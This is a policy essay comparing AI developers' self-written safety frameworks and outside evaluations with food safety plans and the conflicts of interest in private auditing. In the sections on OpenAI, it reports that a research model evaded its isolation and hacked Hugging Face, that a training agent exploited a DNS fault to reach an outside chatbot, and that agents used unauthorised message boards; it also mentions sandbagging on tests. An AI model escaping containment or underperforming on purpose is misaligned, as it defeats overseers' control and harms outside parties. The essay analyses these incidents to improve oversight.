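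The cyber tiers are among the most developed parts of the framework. OpenAI describes no tiers for manipulation, which it thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after release. It calls its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except those for AI that improves itself. OpenAI's caution is understandable because nobody has settled how to measure these risks. But a food company that identified Salmonella as a hazard could not wait for better science before including a control in its plan.

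### Who sets the limit and who runs the test

The peanut butter maker also chooses its own controls and tests. But it does not decide what Salmonella is or whether Salmonella makes people ill. Outsiders can test the finished food, and contaminated food is illegal even if the company followed its plan. If the roaster doesn't kill the Salmonella, someone outside the company has a good chance of finding out.

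An AI developer often sets the threshold, designs the test, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and interprets the result. A company that wanted to release a model could make any of these choices more lenient, and outsiders would struggle to show that it had. Even a company acting in good faith can have trouble judging whether a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

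Developers sometimes apply inconvenient thresholds to themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's own policy, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. The company had already slowed its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments that had shown the growing risks, the early evidence about Astra and a security breach by one of OpenAI's own models.

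That July, while OpenAI was testing models' hacking ability, an unreleased research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had said in its May framework that models ran in isolated environments with outside connections restricted by default. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

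In food terms, OpenAI had a control but had not shown that it worked against this hazard. Food companies make the same mistake. No one had traced an American outbreak to peanut butter before 2006, so a plan written in 2005 could easily have missed Salmonella. But hazards change faster in AI. Salmonella does not become resistant to roasting from one year to the next, while each new model may be able to get around controls that worked on the previous one.

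OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds about 20 percent to the computing needed. OpenAI also said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

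### Safety cases

Some developers want to replace a list of thresholds with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries already use them. Under a threshold, a company can proceed if its tests find no dangerous capability, but a safety case has to give positive reasons for thinking that the system is safe.

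OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that AI models would be harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants, because they become more complex in unexpected ways as they improve.

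By 18 November OpenAI had a more definite procedure, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short of its standard, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

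The evidence that matters depends on the stage:

- During research, OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out, to test the barriers.
- Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore relies more on tests of how the model behaves, along with software that blocks dangerous requests.
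- Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. Afterwards it also looks for accounts that misuse them.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This response is much like the corrective action in a food safety plan, and OpenAI carried it out faster than any agency could have written a rule.

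However, OpenAI judges its own safety cases. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. Britain's offshore oil industry uses a stricter arrangement, which the government introduced after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator writes its own safety case, but it cannot run the platform until a public regulator accepts the case. This arrangement draws on the company's knowledge of its own equipment but gives the regulator the final decision. It only works if the regulator has people who can find flaws in the safety case.

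### What the laws demand

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires a framework that explains how the developer sets and assesses its thresholds, reviews its safeguards before deployment, uses outside evaluators, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the risks of using models inside the company. The developer has to review the framework every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. New York's amended RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027.

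California's attorney general can sue a developer that publishes no framework or breaks its own. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer with a very lax framework can comply by following it. Unlike the FDA, the state cannot demand a new risk analysis when a hazard appears.

The European Union's rules are closer to those for food. Companies that sign the EU's code must write a framework for their most capable models and give it to the Commission. The AI Act separately requires all providers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can therefore find a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company has followed its own framework, and can demand better ones or restrict the model.

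Punishing companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI keeps its legal framework separate from its Preparedness Framework, which describes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in separate documents. Companies have good reasons to do this, since laws define risks differently and a company may want to experiment with stricter rules. But this also lets a company put its most ambitious commitments in the documents a regulator is least able to enforce.

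### How Anthropic changed its own rules

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. The policies and the company's record of changes to them show advantages and dangers of letting a developer revise its own rules.

| Date | Change | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three | Looser |
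| March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring one level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry; promised regular risk reports | Looser on when to stop, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
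| May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

The first change came after Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days late. The company argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed, poorer tests, which is plausible. The May 2025 change is harder to judge, because Anthropic relaxed the requirement eight days before it first applied that level of security to a model.

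The February 2026 revision was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do, and says the company "cannot commit" to following the second list unilaterally. For example, it recommends that any developer whose AI can automate research make a strong case that even malicious employees could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that stage is to research security, keep detailed logs, test its models and publish a report with outside review.

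Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones might set the pace of AI development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly leads its competitors and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. The argument about competitors may be correct, but a developer could use it to justify almost any relaxation of its safety plan, because there will usually be a competitor close behind. OpenAI had already adopted a similar exception in April 2025, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

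This undermines one of the original reasons for these policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains that the policies were supposed to make companies work urgently on safeguards. If a company could not train its next model until the safeguards were ready, it would have a strong incentive to finish them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature that early policies shared. The incentive is much weaker if the company can revise the condition when it becomes burdensome.

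*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, still argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody will follow. It calls the new risk reports valuable but notes that they rely largely on the company's own account. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies.

Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer decide whether a risk report is adequate, though the board and the Trust must also approve it if the case depends heavily on what competitors are doing. The policy guarantees a full outside review only when a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Outsiders also check procedures in a separate yearly review, but they don't judge the results. Anthropic says in the same policy that it would probably be best for third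 parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. This is a change from 2024, when it asked California not to judge the content of safety plans.

### Speed, fit and independent grades

The argument for letting companies write their own safety plans is that they can update them quickly and know their own operations. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026, whereas the FDA's rules took years. A fixed government test for dangerous capabilities could be out of date before it took effect. A list of controls written for OpenAI's research computers would not help a company with different systems, just as a roasting temperature would not help a lettuce packer.

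But neither advantage requires the company to decide how safe is safe enough. The juice rule lets each producer choose any treatment that kills enough germs. A government could similarly set a maximum level of risk for AI developers and let them choose the safeguards. This is harder for AI because nobody can yet measure the chance of a catastrophe as reliably as a laboratory counts bacteria. Vague wording about safeguards makes the problem worse. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the 2025 version was not "much of a commitment" because it generally did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

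Independent grades can put some pressure on companies in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, had reviewers grade developers in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic got the highest overall grade and led five areas, while OpenAI led on risk assessment because it used a wider range of tests and more varied outside testers. The index covers a company's conduct as well as its published framework, so a good grade does not show that the framework is strong. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, although Mistral had signed the EU's code and xAI had signed part of it.

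## Audits paid for by the companies audited

A safety plan protects people only if the company follows it, but the FDA may visit a food factory only once in five years. Private auditors typically come every year, and in most cases the factory hires them itself.

The process usually starts when a supermarket or large manufacturer tells its suppliers to get a certificate from an outside auditing company. The supplier picks the company, pays it and agrees on a date for the visit. The auditor walks through the plant, reads some of its records and fills in a checklist, and the supplier passes the result on to its buyers. A supplier with a bad score may lose customers, or it may only get a list of faults to correct. The auditor normally has no duty to tell the FDA about any of this.

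Lytton and McAllister (2014), in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing*, explain why audits tend to be weak when the audited company pays for them. Suppliers want the cheapest certificate they can get and auditors want their business, so an auditor gains by being less rigorous, even if nobody offers a bribe. An auditing firm that sends two people for three days will charge more and find more faults, and it will lose clients to a firm that sends one person for an afternoon. Lytton and McAllister consider this conflict of interest built into any system in which the audited company pays, and they give credit ratings and environmental audits as other examples.

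Auditors paid by the companies they audit still have some reasons to be careful. They have reputations to protect, and buyers don't want to sell food that makes their customers ill. But a buyer who sees only the certificate can't easily tell a careful audit from a quick one. Even a certificate from a poor audit is useful to the buyer, who can point to it after an outbreak.

### Top ratings before three outbreaks

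In March 2008, the auditing company AIB International gave the Peanut Corporation of America's factory in Blakely, Georgia, a score of 910 out of 1,000, months before Salmonella in the factory's products began making people ill. Food Engineering reports that AIB counted this as "superior", and that a second auditor gave the factory 91 out of 100 in April. AIB also rated the peanut company's Texas plant "superior", and investigators later found Salmonella there too, according to Medical Xpress (2009). Bart Stupak, who chaired the House subcommittee investigating the outbreak, blamed an "obvious and inherent conflict of interest".

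The peanut company paid for AIB's audit, which it needed to satisfy Kellogg and other customers. A newspaper investigation reprinted by the law firm Marler Clark found that the company knew the auditor was coming and that he had less than a day to check the whole plant. He was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts easily carry Salmonella, and his instructions did not require him to test for it.

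Changing who paid for the audits would not have fixed all of this. AIB's president later learned that seven tests at Peanut Corporation of America in early 2008 had found Salmonella, and that the company had retested, gotten negative results and shipped the food. Even an independent auditor can't act on results he never sees. In 2014 a jury convicted the company's owner, Stewart Parnell, of fraud and other crimes, and a judge later sentenced him to 28 years in prison.

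Nestlé relied on its own inspectors rather than the certificates. It sent them to the peanut company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and both times refused to buy, according to *Why would anyone brag about AIB?*, a scathing post on the food safety blog barfblog. AIB visited in different years, so the comparison isn't exact. But Nestlé's inspectors worked for a company that would have had to recall its own products if they made a mistake.

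The same post reports that AIB gave the DeCoster family's Iowa egg business a "superior" rating and a "recognition of achievement" in June 2010. Two months later, the business recalled hundreds of millions of eggs. FDA investigators found mice, flies and manure piled up to eight feet high at its farms.

The third case is Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower. An auditor gave its packing shed 96 points out of 100 in July 2011, according to Meat+Poultry, and the same firm had rated it "superior" a year earlier. *The Deadly 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak*, by the victims' lawyer Bill Marler, dates the audit to 25 July, days before the first person fell ill. Listeria on the farm's cantaloupes sickened 147 people, 33 of whom died, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

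House Energy and Commerce Committee staff found through interviews that the auditor had graded the cantaloupe farm on basic industry standards rather than the FDA's guidance for produce (CIDRAP, *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak*, 2012). The owners had also bought used equipment partly on an auditor's advice, and the FDA later named that equipment as a probable factor in the outbreak. An auditor who recommends a change has a reason not to criticize it the following year.

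Food Safety News' *Congressional Probe Finds Many to Blame for Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak* describes a farm, a distributor, an auditing company and the subcontractor that did the inspection all blaming one another. A representative of an auditing company told the investigators that audits are not intended to help clients improve their food safety standards, according to Salon's *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012). Retailers were relying on those audits to make sure the food was safe.

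The farm may even have earned its score of 96 by meeting nearly everything on the checklist. If so, a more honest or better-paid auditor using the same checklist would have given it much the same score. The melon farm's auditor was measuring the wrong things, which is a different problem from the peanut factory auditor's lack of knowledge and test results.

### What government inspectors missed

Public inspectors did little better. Georgia's agriculture department inspected the Blakely factory several times between 2006 and 2008, partly on the FDA's behalf, and reported only minor problems. The FDA had not inspected it directly since 2001, and it obtained the company's damning test results only after the outbreak, by demanding records under emergency powers. The Texas plant had operated for years without a state inspection.

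The FDA had never inspected Jensen Farms or the Iowa egg farms before their outbreaks, although Department of Agriculture employees worked at the egg farms, grading eggs for quality. So for many food businesses, the realistic alternative to a weak private audit was no inspection.

These failures had different causes from AIB's. Georgia's state inspectors had no client to lose by finding fault, but they had little time in the plant and no routine access to its laboratory results, so they missed the problem despite their independence.

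### Private audits under the food safety law

Congress limited the Act's accredited auditors to imports. Under Section 307, the FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which approve the auditors who certify foreign food plants. *The Battle between Public and Private Food Safety Standards*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, explains that these auditors are not agents of the FDA and that the plants pay them.

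Congress tried to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Audits that lead to a certificate must be unannounced, and the auditor must send the report to the FDA within 45 days. Individual auditors normally can't certify a plant they audited in the previous 13 months. Auditors must disclose their financial ties and tell the FDA at once if they find a condition that could seriously endanger public health. Under these rules, an auditor who had seen the Blakely factory's test results would have had to report them.

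The rules have had little effect because companies seldom need the certificates. An importer can join the voluntary scheme for faster entry if it gets its foreign suppliers certified and pays the FDA a yearly fee, but few importers have thought this worthwhile. The FDA can also demand a certificate for a food that it considers risky, but it has reserved this power for narrow circumstances.

The FDA's detailed rules gave private audits a larger role by normally requiring yearly supplier audits for deadly hazards. The auditor needs suitable training or experience but not accreditation under section 307. The rules forbid linking payment to the result, but the supplier may still choose and pay the auditor. The stricter requirements of section 307 therefore cover few of the audits that companies use.

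### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The three food cases became famous because people died or fell ill, and AIB alone inspected more than 10,000 sites in a single year, so they can't show how often audits are wrong. Measuring that requires sending a second inspector to the same plants at about the same time.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies audits paid for by the factories audited in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator has to recertify auditors every two years and can disqualify those who file false reports. No auditing firm may audit the same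 factory for more than three years in a row.

Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of the 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed system for two years. The rest stayed under the usual one.

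| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees; in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | Engineers repeat a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
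| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29 percent | About 5 percent |

The engineers came from independent colleges that never audited these factories. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the experiment, they also visited factories under the usual system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two groups fairly.

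The gap between the auditors' and engineers' readings was especially wide for soot and dust from boilers. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19 percent of the engineers' readings fell in that range. If factories had really been aiming just below the limit, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

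Across all pollutants, the reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution when the researchers had assigned them than when a factory had hired them. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, so the improvement came from giving auditors a financial reason to report it truthfully rather than from finding better auditors.

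Factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because an honest report changed what a factory did only if it was likely to lead to a serious penalty. The regulator warned of closure or cut off power in more than 70 percent of its actions against factories that exceeded a limit tenfold, but in less than 10 percent of those against factories slightly over.

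Duflo and her colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They tested the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests the bonuses mattered, but the researchers had not randomised that change. Each year, roughly 30 percent of the factories did not file a report. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors.

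Even so, this is much better evidence than the food scandals, because it shows what happened in ordinary audits and how that changed with the incentives. It also shows that a licence achieves little by itself. Gujarat's auditors already needed a certificate from the regulator and could lose it for lying, but that threat had little effect while nobody was checking their readings.

### Who tests AI models, and on whose terms

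Outside testers of AI models include public bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, and also non-profits and companies. METR and Apollo Research specialise in testing what AI agents can do without supervision and whether the agents deceive people.

The developer decides what outside testers see, which affects how much they can find. Someone who can only type questions into the public version of a model may miss a dangerous ability that the safeguards hide, or one that appears only with better tools. A tester who can also read the model's written reasoning is more likely to notice when it deliberately does badly on a test. But with wider access, a careless tester could leak the model or details of its weaknesses.

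OpenAI describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation" and has published their terms of work. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI gives them early versions of its models and sometimes the models' reasoning. OpenAI pays them in money or computing time, whatever they conclude. It reviews their drafts to remove confidential or dangerous details but not to change their conclusions. These terms remove the most direct incentive to please OpenAI, but assessors may still hope to be invited to test the next model, and OpenAI has no obligation to invite them.

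METR takes no payment for its assessments, but its work on the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how much a developer can still control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes what METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, agreed with OpenAI. The investigators could study how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the damage had spread, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. Nearly all their data covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined, though OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

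Three people did the work over six days at OpenAI's offices, according to a copy of the full report posted by beSpacific (2026). They had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke to OpenAI's staff. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Greenblatt, one of the three, called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

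It probably is one, since few companies in any industry would show outsiders so much about an embarrassing failure within two months. But the questions left out were the ones an auditor would normally ask. A food inspector who could study how Salmonella spread through a factory, but not whether the cleaning worked, would learn a lot without being able to say whether the factory was safe. The Decoder reported that METR itself had called for independent researchers to conduct or review investigations into why such incidents happen.

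METR accepted similar conditions for its first Frontier Risk Report, a study of whether AI agents inside a company could deliberately cause harm. According to a summary of METR's posts, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read confidential evidence, and each could approve which of that evidence was made public. Publishing one report on four competitors makes it harder for any of them to rely on a favourable evaluator. A company that disliked the result could still refuse to take part next time.

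### What the laws require

California and New York let developers decide whether to use outside evaluators. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses them and, when it releases a new model, to disclose how far they were involved. A developer could comply by disclosing that it used none. Earlier versions of both states' bills required audits, but legislators removed the requirement.

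The European code requires more. A company that signs the safety chapter must have independent outsiders evaluate its most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The company still chooses the evaluator, and the code does not define in practical terms how much access is enough. The AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This is the closest any of these laws comes to Gujarat's reform, because the developer has no say in who does the testing. These evaluations are not routine audits, because the Commission can use the power only when it lacks the information to judge whether a developer is complying or when it is investigating a systemic risk.

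The US House draft of June 2026 would require twice-yearly audits of four leading developers. Auditors in Gujarat already visited three times a year, but frequent visits are of limited value if the audited company can replace an auditor who finds too much.

### Licensed private verifiers

Some people want governments to license private companies to supervise AI developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version called regulatory markets. A government would set the required results, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieved them. Every developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would compete for clients, and the government would check their work and withdraw the licences of those that fell short.

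Private regulators could pay enough to hire people who would otherwise work for the developers, and they could change their methods faster than an agency can rewrite a rule. Competition might also produce cheaper tests that work just as well.

It might equally produce lenient ones, as it did in Gujarat and in food. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would judge the private regulators by results. That could work for common harms, such as errors by a medical chatbot, because the government could count them, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a private regulator has four clients, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, which would be far too high. There would still be about a two in three chance of ten years passing without one. Even a very lax regulator would therefore probably have no catastrophes on its record when its licence came up for renewal.

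The original version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let a developer sued over an injury use a certificate from a licensed private body as a defence. This would have encouraged developers to have their models certified, but it would also have made a lenient certificate much more valuable. In the food system, a good audit score helps a supplier win customers but doesn't stop the victims of an outbreak from suing the supplier.

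*Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence* (2019) considers letting people harmed by bad food sue careless auditors. An auditor who might have to pay victims has a financial reason to be thorough. For AI, this would work best on moderate harms. A small non-profit that tests AI systems could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe, and the threat of a lawsuit might make it stop testing.

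### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on the developer's staff, who know which records exist and which questions to ask. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed that this relationship can be fragile.

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of the month. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had dismissed him for the way he did it.

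The other two gave different accounts. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she could see it only because the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

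OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not said publicly what each person did.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. An employer may have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, and an employee can break a sensible rule while doing valuable work. The accusation Wang describes has nothing to do with METR, which counts somewhat against the idea that OpenAI was punishing contact with evaluators. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed the person responsible for talking to its investigators because of how he talked to them, and never gave him the details.

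The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation whatever OpenAI's motive was. The three dismissed employees wrote that they feared the company would use their case to end its work with METR or give auditors much narrower access. Other employees may now decide it is safer to answer evaluators' questions as briefly as possible. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to the right people inside the company, but it doesn't mention telling a private evaluator.

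### Who should choose and pay, and who should write the test

The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to take the choice of auditor away from the company. For AI, a public agency should choose the evaluator from a list of qualified ones. Assigning a new one at random every year would be a mistake, because it takes weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and her colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn about the client, as a financial auditor does with a client's books. A developer should be able to object to an evaluator for a specific reason, such as ties to a competitor, but not to pick the replacement.

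Few evaluators are capable of this work, so an agency would have few to choose from at first. The shortage is a reason to start with only the largest developers and to have public testers such as CAISI do some of the evaluations. It doesn't justify letting developers choose their own evaluators, because they would be choosing from the same short list.

Developers should fund evaluations, but they should not pay evaluators directly. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would start and leading companies would pay into. A shared fund would stop any one company from punishing an evaluator by withholding its fee. But developers may all prefer gentle evaluations, so an industry association should not decide who receives the money. A compulsory levy that a public agency collects and spends would be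 safer. A fee of this general kind failed in 2010, as the GMA wanted, and AI developers might resist one too.

Independent funding for AI evaluators will achieve little without a legal right of access. Unlike food auditors, who depend on their clients for money, METR depends on developers for permission to enter their buildings and examine their models. If a law gave the assigned evaluator a right of access and protected employees who answered its questions, a developer could no longer end an unwelcome investigation by declining to renew that permission.

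Re-checks would have to work differently from those in Gujarat. A developer could keep an exact copy of each model an evaluator tests, so that another team could repeat some of the tests later. But the agency should not pay evaluators according to how well their results match. While engineers measuring soot can expect the same answer, two good teams looking for dangerous abilities may find different ones, and a bonus for agreement would discourage the unusual discovery that matters most.

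Developers should help write the tests because they know things that outsiders don't. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots answering a user's questions. An evaluator who tested a modern agent that way could badly underestimate it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) sets out how the forum's members use outside assessors. It describes the assessments as a way to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims" and recommends them "where appropriate". An auditor working for the public would also look for evidence that the claims were false, and would not let the company decide when an assessment was appropriate.

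Governments have started to write their own guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) advises third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, Japan, the United States and the European Union. Meanwhile, OpenAI has said in a statement on its policy plans that it will develop standards with other developers "with or without government support". If the developers finish first, evaluators may adopt their methods simply because nothing else is ready, much as the melon farm's auditor used the industry's checklist instead of the FDA's guidance.

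A public body should therefore decide which questions an audit must answer and what counts as failing, and let developers and evaluators propose the measurements. Evaluators should also be free to report dangers those questions don't cover, and their reports should go to an authority that can act on them. California's law sets no minimum standard for a safety framework, so even an honest audit there would change little if the developer committed to little in its framework.

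## What the food safety law has achieved

The Act's results can't settle the argument between capture and expertise. A fall in food poisoning wouldn't prove that the industry's help improved the law. Illness could also have fallen under a law that the industry had weakened, just by less than under the House's stricter bill, and nobody can observe what that bill would have done. A well-written law could also fail because Congress didn't fund it. It is hard even to tell whether the Act has reduced illness at all.

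### Why 76 million became 48 million

In 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that food made 76 million Americans ill each year. Officials now usually quote a figure of 48 million. The Act can't have caused the drop, because the CDC published the lower figure in December 2010, before Obama signed the Act, using data mostly from 2000 to 2008.

Both figures are estimates, because most people with food poisoning never see a doctor. Most of the difference comes from the estimate of illnesses with no identified cause, which went from 62 million to 38 million. The CDC makes this estimate by using surveys that ask people about recent diarrhoea and vomiting, then working out what share probably came from food. For the newer estimate, it had better surveys, left out people who also had a cough or sore throat, and excluded infections caught abroad.

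New methods can also raise an estimate. The CDC's figure for *Campylobacter*, a common cause of diarrhoea, rose from 845,000 infections in 2011 to 1.9 million for 2019. *Epidemiology of Campylobacteriosis Reported to the Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network* attributes this to better detection and a higher estimate of how many cases doctors miss. Neither this rise nor the fall to 48 million is good evidence of the Act's effect.

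### Infection rates

FoodNet is a better guide to trends. This network of ten state health departments and three federal agencies has counted laboratory-diagnosed infections since 1996, in areas that now hold 16 percent of the population. Louis, Weller and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Illnesses Caused by Four Foodborne Pathogens Over Four Decades*, give these yearly rates per 100,000 people:

| | 2006–08, older method | 2017, older method | 2016–18, newer method | 2024, newer method |
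|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella* | 15.0 | 14.5 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| *Campylobacter* | 12.7 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 20.6 (2023) |
| Toxin-producing *E. coli* | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| *Listeria* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The newer method includes infections found only by rapid tests and leaves out those caught abroad, so rates from the two methods are not comparable. In the *E. coli* row, for example, the rate for 2017 is 0.9 by the older method, but the average for 2016 to 2018 is 4.6 by the newer one.

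The FDA's main factory rule applied to the largest companies from September 2016 and to the smallest from September 2018, so the newer figures come closest to a before-and-after comparison. They are discouraging, because *Salmonella* stayed level and the other three rose.

That doesn't prove the rules failed, partly because diagnosis was changing at the same time. Laboratories used to find these infections by growing bacteria from patients' samples. Since 2013 they have increasingly used rapid tests that detect a germ's genetic material or proteins, which pick up milder illnesses that doctors would once have missed. *Effect of Diagnostic Test Type on Detection of Salmonella Infections* (Tierney, Louis and colleagues, 2026) compares 2006–14 with 2015–23. The overall rate of *Salmonella* infections barely changed, from 15.8 to 16.1 per 100,000. But the rate of infections confirmed by growing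 the bacteria fell by 9 percent, from 15.7 to 14.3, while the rate of unconfirmed ones rose from 0.07 to 1.86.

Tierney and colleagues warn that rapid tests may be making real progress hard to see. That is possible, but the 9 percent fall is not clear evidence of progress, because laboratories don't always try to grow the bacteria after a positive rapid test. The researchers also chose their two periods to match the arrival of the tests, not the Act's rules, and the later period includes the pandemic, when reported food poisoning dropped.

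These figures could easily mask a success. Suppose the foods covered by the factory rule cause a quarter of *Salmonella* infections, and the rule prevents a fifth of those. The overall rate would fall by 5 percent, or about 0.8 per 100,000, which is less than half the increase in unconfirmed infections alone.

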